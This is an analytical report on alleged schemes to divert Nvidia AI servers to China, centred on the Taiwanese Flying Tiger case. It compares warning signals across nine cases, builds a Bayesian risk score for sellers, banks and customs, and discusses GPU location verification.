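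Prosecutors have not said how Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing DigiTimes, reports that Flying Tiger declared itself the end user, said the servers would stay in Taiwan, and ordered through Albatron. So the file contained an approved buyer, an end-user agreement, an order from an established distributor and a report of a completed inspection.

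According to The Next Web (2026), Chang and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

The visit showed that something existed but not that it matched the order, as with the replicas in the Super Micro case. A B300 server draws around 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. Prosecutors say Chief Telecom's facility lacked the power and bandwidth for that many servers, and that the defendants knew it. An inspector from another office could have asked for the lease and how many kilowatts were reserved for Flying Tiger. In May 2025, two months before the alleged export plan, BIS had advised sellers to ask about power.

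The lease alone might not have been enough, since 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, another report from the same broadcaster, says the scheme involved a fictitious lease. The inspector could have confirmed the real figure with Chief Telecom's engineers or billing department, provided the request did not go through Tsai.

### A buyer without enough money

Prosecutors say Chang also hid that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that the money for the servers came from Chinese companies (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). If so, at least one person at Nvidia had the kind of payment information that sellers in other cases probably never saw.

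The Next Web puts the price of a B300 server in China at around $1 million, nearly double the American price. At roughly $500,000 per server, Flying Tiger's order would have cost about $65 million. Taiwan's free online company registry shows a company's capital, so anyone reviewing the order could have compared Flying Tiger's capital with the cost. A small trading company can lawfully handle large orders with its customers' money, but Flying Tiger claimed it would use the servers itself, so it should have had investors, a loan or a large computing business to pay for them.

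The Chinese money is a weaker warning sign on its own, as it was for ALX's bank in California. Albatron placed the order, so Super Micro may have seen only Albatron as the payer.

Prosecutors say the fugitive Chen made US$21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each, which is believable as profit but far too low as the full price. Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, values the 56 seized servers at more than $15 million, or about $268,000 each. That also looks too low, and Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports that there is no official value.

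### Two servers, then 64, then 64 more

Flying Tiger received the servers in three deliveries of two, 64 and 64. Its original customer could not pay, so Lu allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. For the second delivery, Flying Tiger allegedly gave Super Micro another false statement.

That schedule gave the sellers two good chances to check. Before releasing the second delivery, Super Micro could have asked to see the first two servers running at Chief Telecom, which would have taken about an hour. Flying Tiger might have managed to install two servers for a visit, but showing 66 before the third delivery would have been much harder, provided someone other than Chang and Lin did the checking.

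The exports also contradicted the end-user papers. Flying Tiger had promised to keep every server in Taiwan, so even a shipment to Japan, which would look harmless to most customs officers, was a sign of diversion. Super Micro had the promise and the serial numbers, while Taiwanese customs had the export declarations. If the declarations described the goods correctly, customs could have asked Super Micro about the first B300 servers to leave, and the company could have held back the rest. The exporter's name might not have helped, because another company could have shipped the servers.

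### What stopped the 56 servers

Reports give two accounts of how the authorities found out. Taipei Times (2026) reports that customs officials "detected irregularities" in servers meant for a company in Japan, but does not describe the irregularities. The broadcaster's report on the drug connection says the case grew out of a narcotics investigation and credits Taiwan's coast guard with breaking it.

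Both could be true. Drug investigators may have heard about the servers and told customs which shipment to inspect, in which case the irregularities were easy to find because someone already knew about them. Or customs may have stopped the servers on its own, and the coast guard then connected them to people it was already watching. The first sequence fits slightly better with the report that the case began with drugs, but it is not public when the servers were seized or when investigators first heard about them.

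The table below compares the 56 servers with the 74 that got through. The breakdown by route comes from ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

| | 50 servers | 16 servers | 8 servers | 56 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery from Super Micro | First or second | First or second | Third | Third |
| Route | Indonesia, then China | Directly to China | Japan and Hong Kong, then China | Stopped on the way to Japan |
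| Consignee | Not public | Not public | Probably a company in Japan that defendants had set up | An unnamed company in Japan |
| Declared goods | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Export date | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The public record has too little detail to establish which customs signal, if any, explains why some servers passed and others didn't. The eight servers and the 56 are the most comparable, because they came from the same delivery and were both headed for Japan. If they also had the same consignee, neither the destination nor the consignee can explain why only one group passed. The larger quantity, a change in the description, or a tip might explain it.

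The 16 servers that went directly to China are the most surprising, because that is the route a smuggler would most obviously avoid. Either the papers described them as something else, or customs saw AI servers going to China and no Taiwanese rule required it to stop them. Inspecting boxes or comparing weights could reveal a wrong description, but if no rule applied, even a perfect risk score would have given the officer little to act on.

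Even the full customs file would allow a comparison of only about five shipments, just one of which failed. The first 66 servers left in three batches, and the groups of eight and 56 may have been one shipment each. The declarations could still be very useful if they come out at trial, particularly for their weights and descriptions and for showing whether an officer chose the last shipment before or after hearing from the coast guard.

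### The companies' responses and the state of the case

Neither Nvidia nor Super Micro has been charged. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations quickly. Super Micro told the Associated Press that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. Its cooperation may have led to those arrests even if the investigation began with drugs.

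*輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that Super Micro dismissed the employees involved and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier publicly criticized Super Micro's compliance program. However, prosecutors say the decisive false report in this case came from Nvidia's own manager.

Mills says Nvidia has reportedly cut more than half of the customers on its approved list in Asia. A shorter list may be easier to supervise, but Flying Tiger was on the list, so it would be more useful to know how it got there and who vouched for it.

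Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including Chang, who they say showed a poor attitude after the offense. The Korea Times says they are seeking up to five years for seven. Prosecutors recommended leniency for Lu and Ho, who confessed to all charges and cooperated. Lin, Lu and Ho also face charges under Taiwan's securities law over about NT$39 million that allegedly left Albatron through false invoices.

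Lu's confession somewhat strengthens the account of the resales, but it does not prove the charges against Chang or the others. The latest report, 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*, is from 16 November 2026 and mentions no verdict. According to the report, foreign media had reported that Nvidia privately asked Taiwanese officials for help, and the prosecutors' office said it knew nothing about this.

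### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers | Customer | Chief Telecom; Nvidia and Super Micro, if an independent inspector asked | Before Super Micro approved the sale; date not public | Indictment, unproven |
| Declared end user could not afford its order | Customer | Chang; Albatron; Super Micro, if it checked | Not public | Indictment, as reported in the press |
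| Money for the servers came from Chinese companies | Payment | Chang; probably Flying Tiger's bank | Not public | Indictment, as reported in the press |
| Servers promised to a site in Taiwan left the country | Customer and shipment | Super Micro held the promise; customs held the declarations | First export; too late for that batch | Inferred from the indictment |
| Flying Tiger controlled a company in Japan that could receive the servers | Customer | Japanese company registry, if it listed the real controllers | February 2025 | Indictment, as reported in the press |
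| Irregularities in the shipment of 56 servers | Shipment | Taiwanese customs | Not public; before those servers left | Prosecutors; details not public |

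## Which signals recur, and who could see them

Prosecutors have described nine schemes, counting Luxuriate Your Life and Aperia in Singapore as two, and ALX and Earthmade in Los Angeles as two. Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have pleaded guilty, and Lu and Ho have confessed in Taiwan. Liaw, Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting their charges. No plea is publicly known for the other defendants. Super Micro's Chang is a fugitive, and Taiwan is still looking for the person who ran Flying Tiger.

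In the table below, "yes" means that the public record shows the signal, though usually through unproven allegations or simple inferences from them. "No" means there is evidence that the signal was absent throughout the scheme, and "?" means unknown. One shipment without the signal isn't enough for a "no". For example, Earthmade's packing list described 27 servers correctly, but the scheme allegedly involved over a thousand.

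Some of the columns need explaining:

- **No matching data center** requires evidence about the data center itself, so a delivery to a forwarder doesn't count twice.
- **Repeated route** means more than one shipment toward the same country.
- **Unrelated business** can describe the buyer or another party to the order, such as Zheng's supposed fitness gadget company.
- **Unverified** covers an address or end user that a seller could not have confirmed.
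- **Other payer** means that the money came from someone other than the declared end user.
- **Odd price** means a payment that does not fit what the goods normally cost.

| Scheme | Freight consignee | No matching data center | Description mismatch | Repeated route | New or inactive | Unrelated business | Unverified | Order too large | Other payer | China or Hong Kong money | Logistics payer | Odd price |
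|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Aperia | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| ALX | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Earthmade | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Janford | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Hao Global | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
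| English's orders | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Company-1 | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Flying Tiger | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| **Total "yes"** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The table has 65 unknowns out of 108 cells, so the totals are minimums, and they depend heavily on how much prosecutors have published. Hao Global has nine signals, but its case is documented by a guilty plea and two detailed affidavits. Luxuriate Your Life has none, probably because the police accounts cover its false statements but contain almost nothing about its shipments or payers. The difference in totals therefore doesn't show that Hao Global was the more suspicious customer.

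### The most common signals

Repeated shipments on one route appear in seven schemes, but any lawful customer that buys twice will probably show the same pattern. Oversized orders appear in six schemes and look more useful. There is no evidence against this signal in any scheme, though for Earthmade it is based on the alleged total, and it may be that no single manufacturer saw that total.

ALX's "yes" for an unverified end user is based on Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*. In 2023 ALX allegedly gave Super Micro an invoice for an order worth more than $28.4 million for a customer in Singapore, and a US official later found that the customer did not exist at the stated address. At Earthmade's price, that would buy about 100 servers holding 800 GPUs, far more than the 200 or so H100s in other press reports, so at least one of these accounts is incomplete. Either way, the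 order was very large for a three-person company, and Super Micro could have looked up the customer before shipping.

The description mismatch is marked "yes" for only one case, although ALX allegedly mislabeled goods too. It isn't publicly known whether ALX's label conflicted with the shipment's weight or value, a mismatch an officer could have noticed without opening a box.

FinCEN and BIS had told banks to look for customers paying far above the market price, but that signal never appears in these cases. Hao Global's orders averaged about $22,900 per chip, an unremarkable price. The markup probably came later, in China. Hao Global's bank would have seen a little over $50 million arrive from China and about $53 million go to Lenovo, with no obvious profit.

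One warning sign outside the table was almost as common as an oversized order. In five schemes, another fact contradicted what the buyer had said about the end user:

- Luxuriate Your Life planned to lease out servers it was supposed to use.
- Aperia allegedly resold its servers.
- ALX's goods went to a country missing from its order papers.
- Hao Global's chips for an American end user flew to Singapore.
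- Flying Tiger's servers left Taiwan.

Only the first of these contradictions could be seen before any goods moved. If somebody had compared the records, they could have found the others in time to protect later shipments.

### Who held the signals, and when

The next table assigns each "yes" to the party best placed to notice it. "Seller" means the company that supplied the accused buyer or reseller, and the count for this group includes facts that company could have found by asking. "Government" includes customs in Singapore and Taiwan.

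| Scheme | Seller | Bank | Government | Needed two holders | Earliest warning among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None known |
| Aperia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | After the first shipment |
| ALX | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Before August 2023 |
| Earthmade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | January 2024, after shipments allegedly began |
| Janford | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | By late 2024 |
| Hao Global | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | October 2024, with the first order |
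| English's orders | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | By 26 January 2024, before anything shipped |
| Company-1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2024 or 2025 |
| Flying Tiger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Before Super Micro approved the sale |
| **Total** | **17** | **6** | **9** | **3** | |

Sellers are best placed to spot the warning signs because they learn about the customer first. They can check a company's age, business and address when it places an order, and the purchase order shows the size of the order. A repeated shipping route can't appear until the second shipment.

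Banks may have had similar payment warnings months before the published examples. Those examples date from January 2024 for ALX and Earthmade and January 2025 for Hao Global, and in each case purchases or shipments had allegedly begun by then. Prosecutors tend to pick out one or two striking payments, and somebody must have paid for the earlier orders too.

If the buyers paid by transfer, Aperia's bank had months to notice the resales. *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the 41 alleged transactions from May 2024 to February 2025, about one a week. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values them at more than US$100 million, an average of at least $2.4 million each. That total may be well below the US$250 million that prosecutors first gave for Wei and Woon, so the 917 servers may be only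 part of what Aperia bought.

### Where nobody saw enough alone

Split records hindered detection most in the ALX and Aperia cases. ALX's bank, Super Micro and the US government each held a different part of the record, so none of them could tell from its own files that a Chinese company was paying for servers supposedly meant for someone in Singapore. In the Aperia case, the suppliers had the promise about the end user, and the bank probably had the evidence of resales.

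In New York, two logistics companies each had part of the evidence. A representative of the company that ran the New Jersey warehouse had seen boxes marked Nvidia. According to O'Neill, every shipment that company handled for its Chinese client went on to the same New York warehouse, which belonged to a shipping company that was declaring "adapters" for export. The shipping company's employees knew that someone in Hong Kong was directing those exports, and its papers named an employee of a Shenzhen company as the contact for the supposed exporter in Colorado. If the two companies had shared this information, they would have realized that Nvidia hardware was probably leaving the country declared as adapters.

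Agents also found an invoice on one of the New Jersey pallets. It was for 100 H200s that an Australian company had bought from an American supplier, and it listed Australia as the final destination. The supplier's file may have looked normal, and only someone in the warehouse could have seen the invoice next to goods that were apparently on their way to China.

Earthmade's bank, on the other hand, could perhaps have questioned the payments it saw using only its own records. In five other schemes, a seller could arguably have found enough warning signs by itself: English's orders, Janford, Hao Global, Company-1 and Flying Tiger. But in three of those, people inside the seller or supplier were allegedly part of the scheme, and Lenovo released Hao Global's first order. English's is the only one of the five in which the sellers are known to have refused because of what they found.

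### Small fronts, established buyers and insiders

The three small buyers, ALX, Janford and Hao Global, have a "yes" in 21 of their 36 cells. The two established buyers, Aperia and Company-1, have a "yes" in 4 of their 24. Some of that gap reflects what prosecutors chose to publish, but some probably reflects a real difference between the buyers, because an established company has a real office, a plausible business and a history of orders.

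A seller that checked only for new companies, odd names and empty offices might miss most of the chips, even if it caught most of the small schemes. Aperia and Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.75 billion of servers between them, at least ten times as much as the three small buyers ordered.

The "unverified" column has the same weakness. All three "no" entries are for companies the sellers already knew: Aperia was an Nvidia partner, Company-1 was a top customer, and Flying Tiger was on Nvidia's whitelist. The sellers would have learned nothing new by confirming that these companies existed. For Company-1 and Flying Tiger, independently checking their data center space and power would have been more useful.

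The second table may overstate the sellers' lead, because the person in a position to notice a signal may have been in on the scheme. Eight of the 17 signals assigned to sellers come from Janford, Company-1 and Flying Tiger, where a supplier's owner or a seller's own staff allegedly helped. An honest colleague could still have noticed some of these signals, as Super Micro's compliance team did when it held shipments to Company-1.

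Insiders had less control over bank and government records than over the seller's own files. Nvidia's manager in Taiwan, for example, presumably could not hide Flying Tiger's alleged Chinese funding from its bank. Outside records are therefore most useful when the seller's own file shows the fewest warning signs.

### What exposed the schemes

| Scheme | What first exposed it | Evidence that came later |
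|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life and Aperia | Anonymous tip about server exports | Seized phones and computers; bank statements |
| ALX | Not public | Export and business records; seized phones |
| Earthmade | Not public | Payment records; email to a Malaysian official |
| Janford | Not public | Records of wires from China |
| Hao Global | Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, for reasons not public; information about the New Jersey warehouse came later | Undercover visit; group chats; cooperating witness |
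| English's orders | Nvidia's check stopped the sale; a former participant emailed BIS | Kelly's phone |
| Company-1 | Not public | Warehouse camera footage |
| Flying Tiger | Customs irregularities, a drug investigation, or both | Searches of three companies |

Tips are the most common known starting point for these investigations. They prompted the investigations of both Singapore schemes and of English's orders, and one may have led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. It is unclear who gave agents that information. Erich Grunewald, who supports a bill in Congress to encourage whistleblowers, told The Wire China that someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". O'Neill reports that agents interviewed the warehouse operator's representative on the same day they received the information. If the representative was the source, the missing descriptions and the boxes marked Nvidia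 may have helped expose the network.

Fox writes that law enforcement approached an employee of Yuan's company, who then agreed to provide information, so agents must already have been looking at the company.

No investigation is known to have started with a seized phone. Agents took the ALX defendants' phones and Kelly's only late in those investigations. The camera footage in the Super Micro case also came from an investigation already under way. According to Patel, it allegedly shows Sun and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers. Such a swap could have fooled an inspector who checked only the stickers.

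No bank report is publicly known to have started any of the cases, but such reports are confidential, so one could have prompted the ALX, Earthmade or Janford investigation. The role of customs is also hard to judge. Agents stopped goods in Atlanta and Taiwanese officials stopped 56 servers, but it is unclear whether they picked out those shipments because of the paperwork or already knew which ones to look for.

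BIS may also have had signals that it lacked the staff to follow up. CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who describes the bureau as chronically short of resources and notes that a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than its annual enforcement budget. An agency with so few resources will tend to investigate when someone sends it screenshots, and may never get to an odd export filing that nobody has reported.

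This affects the first table too. If tips expose many of the cases, the known schemes will tend to involve a nervous partner, a talkative employee or a suspicious warehouse manager. A small group whose members trusted one another and used a well-chosen company name would be less likely to appear among the nine, and its shipments might show a different mix of signals.

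## Scoring the cases before the goods left

A risk score combines several warning signs into one number, so that a seller or an agency with too many orders to investigate can start with the most suspicious ones. The simplest version gives one point for each of the twelve warning signs present. By the day before each company's last shipment, Hao Global would have scored nine, ALX seven and Company-1 three, although Company-1 allegedly bought far more than the other two combined.

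Simply counting warning signs gives a repeated shipping route, which most lawful repeat customers also have, the same importance as a data center without enough power. It also counts some facts several times. When Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, paid Hao Global, that one payment added a point each for an unexpected payer, money from Hong Kong and payment by a logistics company. Weighting the signs can correct both problems, but the weights require numbers that nobody has measured.

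### From warning signs to odds

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in diversion than in lawful trade. Bayes' rule says how to use it. Start with the odds that any buyer is diverting goods, then multiply by the ratio for each signal that this buyer shows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1 buyer in 200 is a diverter, so the prior odds are 1:199. A new customer shows three signals with likelihood ratios of 8, 5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 400, which raises the odds to 400:199, a probability of 400 ÷ 599, or about 67%.

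This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, which is often false. Independence means that among diverters, and separately among lawful buyers, seeing one signal doesn't make another more likely. If the signals with ratios of 8 and 10 tend to appear together, their combined ratio might be 20 instead of 80. The odds then rise only to 100:199, a probability of about 33%, half of what it would be if the signals were independent.

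The absence of a signal is also evidence. If 40% of diverters and 5% of lawful buyers show a signal, finding it multiplies the odds of diversion by 8. Finding that it is absent multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, so the odds should fall by roughly a third, provided the check was independent.

### Weights for the twelve signals

The score below uses points because adding them is easier than multiplying ratios. Each point doubles the odds that the buyer is a diverter. If 1 in 200 buyers is a diverter, the probability is about 4% at 3 points, 24% at 6, 56% at 8 and 84% at 10. The 1 in 200 base rate is invented, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing cases.

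| Signal | Points | Odds multiplied by | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching data center | 4 | 16 | Seller |
| Description mismatch | 4 | 16 | Government |
| Unverified end user or address | 3 | 8 | Seller |
| Unrelated business | 3 | 8 | Seller, bank or government |
| Logistics payer | 3 | 8 | Bank |
| Order too large | 2 | 4 | Seller |
| Freight consignee | 2 | 4 | Government |
| China or Hong Kong money | 2 | 4 | Bank |
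| Other payer | 2 | 4 | Only pooled records |
| Odd price | 2 | 4 | Seller |
| New or inactive company | 1 | 2 | Seller, bank or government |
| Repeated route | 0 | 1 | Seller or government |

The weights are judgments based on how easily an honest buyer could explain each signal. For example, many honest AI companies are new, but few lawful buyers order servers without having anywhere to run them.

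To avoid counting the same fact twice, only the highest-scoring signal counts in each of three groups: data center and order size, end user and freight consignee, and the three payment signals. The maximum score is therefore 13 points for a seller, 7 for a bank, 10 for the government and 20 for all three together. The previous count assigned each signal to only one holder, but a score can use everything in a holder's files, so ALX's recent founding now counts for its bank as well as for Super Micro.

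There seems to be no published diversion score with measured weights to compare with this one. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's screening in Asia involved phone calls and field inspectors who checked whether customers' businesses were genuine. Any weights Nvidia used are not public. The closest comparison is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which rates ten ways of checking exports as low, medium or high in effectiveness. It rates comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low, while an unrelated business gets three points in this score.

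Both could be right, because effectiveness partly depends on how easy a check is to evade. Janford could have passed this check with a better name, but the mismatch was still informative. Avellar and Grunewald also rate document checks low because people can forge documents. For the same reason, a certificate signed by the buyer doesn't lower anyone's score here.

### Scores on two dates

This report scores each case as of two dates, the day before the first charged shipment left and the day before the last. Many exact dates are not public. The report treats the December 2024 shipment as the last for ALX, the goods that agents removed on 13 May 2025 as the last for Hao Global, and the mid-May 2025 servers as the last for Company-1. Nothing shipped in English's case, so its two dates are the hold on the first order in early February 2024 and the second attempt that April. The report counts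 shipment papers as available a day ahead, although exporters may file them only hours before a flight, which makes the government's score slightly too high.

The bottom of each range counts only signals that are on the public record and appeared before the goods left. The top also counts every unknown as a warning sign. A signal known to be absent counts as zero instead of lowering the score, so scores for established buyers are on the high side.

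Most of the inputs are still allegations. Only Hsu, Hao Global and Sun are known to have pleaded guilty, and only Lu and Ho to have confessed.

**Day before the first charged shipment**

| Scheme | Plain count | Seller | Bank | Government | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0–11 | 0–13 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 0–20 |
| Aperia | 0–9 | 0–7 | 0–4 | 0–7 | 0–16 |
| ALX | 2–10 | 1–10 | 1–4 | 3–7 | 3–17 |
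| Earthmade | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–4 | 0–7 | 0–17 |
| Janford | 1–11 | 3–13 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 3–20 |
| Hao Global | 3–10 | 6–11 | 1–7 | 0–10 | 6–18 |
| English's orders | 2–8 | 6–11 | 0–4 | 0 | 6–14 |
| Company-1 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 0–19 |
| Flying Tiger | 2–10 | 4–10 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 4–19 |

**Day before the last charged shipment**

| Scheme | Plain count | Seller | Bank | Government | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
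| Luxuriate Your Life | 0–12 | 0–13 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 0–20 |
| Aperia | 1–10 | 0–7 | 0–4 | 0–7 | 0–16 |
| ALX | 7–11 | 6–10 | 3–4 | 3–7 | 8–17 |
| Earthmade | 3–11 | 0–10 | 3–4 | 0–7 | 5–17 |
| Janford | 5–12 | 8–13 | 5–7 | 0–10 | 10–20 |
| Hao Global | 9–11 | 6–11 | 4–7 | 6–10 | 13–18 |
| English's orders | 2–8 | 6–11 | 0–4 | 0 | 6–14 |
| Company-1 | 3–11 | 4–10 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 4–19 |
| Flying Tiger | 5–11 | 4–10 | 2–7 | 0–10 | 6–19 |

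### High from the start

Hao Global's and English's orders have the highest minimum scores on the first date, with six points each from the seller's records alone. Hao Global had no trading history, its order was far too large for an empty office, and the American end user it named was false. English's order involved a company that supposedly sold fitness gadgets, and Nvidia could not verify the Thai customer.

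Both orders scored six points, but Super Micro put English's on hold and Lenovo released Hao Global's. On the invented base rate, six points means about a 24% chance of diversion, so a seller that held orders only when diversion was more likely than not would have released both. Asking a few more questions seems reasonable at that level, especially since a real customer can answer them.

English's score stays at six in April only if Super Micro's file on the middleman carried over to the new order.

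Flying Tiger has four points on the first date because its data center lacked the power for 130 servers. Janford has three because of its name. Both scores assume an honest checker, but prosecutors say an Nvidia manager reported a false inspection in one case and the supplier's owner took part in the other.

### High only later

ALX's score rises from three points to eight. The three points depend on the assumption that its first charged shipment was one of the 21 that went to freight companies. By December 2024, Super Micro could have scored ALX at six points, based on its recent founding, its large order and a customer who did not exist at the stated address. Pooling records would add two points for the bank's evidence of money from Hong Kong and China, raising the probability from 24% to 56%. Sharing records therefore matters more in this case than in any other for getting the probability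 above 50%.

The government's three points for ALX add nothing to the pooled score, because they repeat what Super Micro could already have found out. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where exporters would upload invoices, purchase orders and end-user statements, with language models helping to review them. That would combine the seller's and the government's records, but their list of documents omits the bank records that made the difference for ALX.

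Janford scores three points on the company's name alone, and ten once the allegedly phony address, the order size and the wires from China are added. The information its seller had is enough for eight points, making the seller the only single party whose information gets past 50%. The information Janford's bank had gives five points, because the bank could see a real estate company taking money from China and paying an electronics company.

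Earthmade's score rises from zero to five. Three points come from the Malaysian companies' payments, which its bank could see, and two come from the size of its total orders. The seller column leaves out those two because perhaps no single manufacturer saw the total.

Hao Global's score rises from six to thirteen after the payment from Fortune Global and the shipments of heavy "adapters". But the adapter filings named a company in Colorado, so pooling the records would have helped only if someone had connected that company with Hao Global.

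### Low throughout

Luxuriate Your Life scores zero on both dates because almost nothing relevant is public, so its true score could be anywhere on the scale. Aperia's zero is more meaningful because it was a real cloud company in a suitable business, so two strong signals were absent and its pooled score could be at most 16. Whether its true score was near zero depends mostly on its data center space, since too little would add four points.

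Company-1 scores only four points before the $510 million surge of spring 2025, although its size was a warning sign much earlier. By the fourth quarter of the 2024 financial year, which ended in June 2024, it was already Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer, with about $99.7 million in revenue that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. At Earthmade's price, that would buy about 350 servers, which would need 3.5 megawatts before cooling.

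Even those four points depend on someone having called the data centers. If Super Micro had accepted the allegedly false leases, the data center would have looked adequate and the orders would not have looked too large, so the score would have been zero. CRN also reports that when staff asked about Company-1, the defendants allegedly exchanged draft answers containing false information in encrypted messages.

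The low score also shows a weakness in the points system. An order slightly too large for a buyer's data center gets the same two points as one that is a hundred times too large. A seller could partly correct for this by multiplying the probability of diversion by the value of the goods:

- Company-1's four points give about 7%, which on $510 million of servers is $38 million at risk.
- Janford's ten points give 84%, but on $3.89 million of wires that is only about $3.3 million.
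- Hao Global's thirteen points give 98%, or about $54 million on its $55.6 million order.

Ranking by value at risk would move Company-1 from near the bottom to second among these three. Reviewers would also have to check more large lawful customers, but those customers can most easily prove they have a data center.

### Would other weights change the order?

The next table recalculates the pooled minimum on the last date with different weights. The "Equal weights" column gives two points to every signal except repeated routes, and keeps the overlap rule. The second column doubles the points for payments, and the third doubles the points for data center space and order size. The last column adds all the original points without the overlap rule.

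| Scheme | Plain count | Original weights | Equal weights | Payments doubled | Capacity doubled | No overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 9 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| Janford | 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| ALX | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Flying Tiger | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| English's orders | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Earthmade | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Company-1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
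| Aperia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hao Global comes first under every set of weights. Janford and ALX are always in the top three, although Flying Tiger ties for third place in half of the columns. The two Singapore schemes always come last. The order in the middle changes with the weights. For example, Company-1 ranks above English's orders and Earthmade when capacity counts double, but below both when the weights are equal.

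Missing information affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. Even on the last date, all nine pooled ranges overlap, because Hao Global's minimum of 13 is below every other scheme's maximum. Full records could, in principle, put almost any scheme on top. Among the seller scores on that date, only Janford's and Aperia's ranges don't overlap. So the stable order in the table, like the earlier counts, mostly reflects how much prosecutors have published.

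### How a chip could report its location

All twelve signals come from documents, payments or someone asking a question. A GPU that reports its location would provide evidence that a forged lease can't replace.

One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Bangkok within 3 milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometers. An answer from Shenzhen, roughly 1,700 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has moved, however, because a congested network also causes delays.

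The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Thailand from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia, which would have been a problem in the Aperia case.

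Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective, but note that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. So a location alert couldn't have changed any case's score on the day before its first shipment.

### What was available, and what is now

Nothing public indicates that any charged shipment carried working location reporting. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, as Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, so the hardware did not rule out such reporting. But when Nvidia described its own monitoring software in 2025, it was still developing the product and planned to make it optional. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

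By then, the shipments with known dates in these cases had either left or been stopped by agents. Flying Tiger's export dates are not public, so some of its servers may have left later. Even so, the operator would still have had to install the software.

To use Fleet Intelligence, which is free, a data center operator installs a small program on its servers that sends Nvidia information about the GPUs. Nvidia says the program works with the H100's generation of chips and the two that followed, which leaves out the A100. Only the two newer generations, which include the B200 and B300, support attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. A dishonest operator might therefore find it easier to send made-up reports for an H100.

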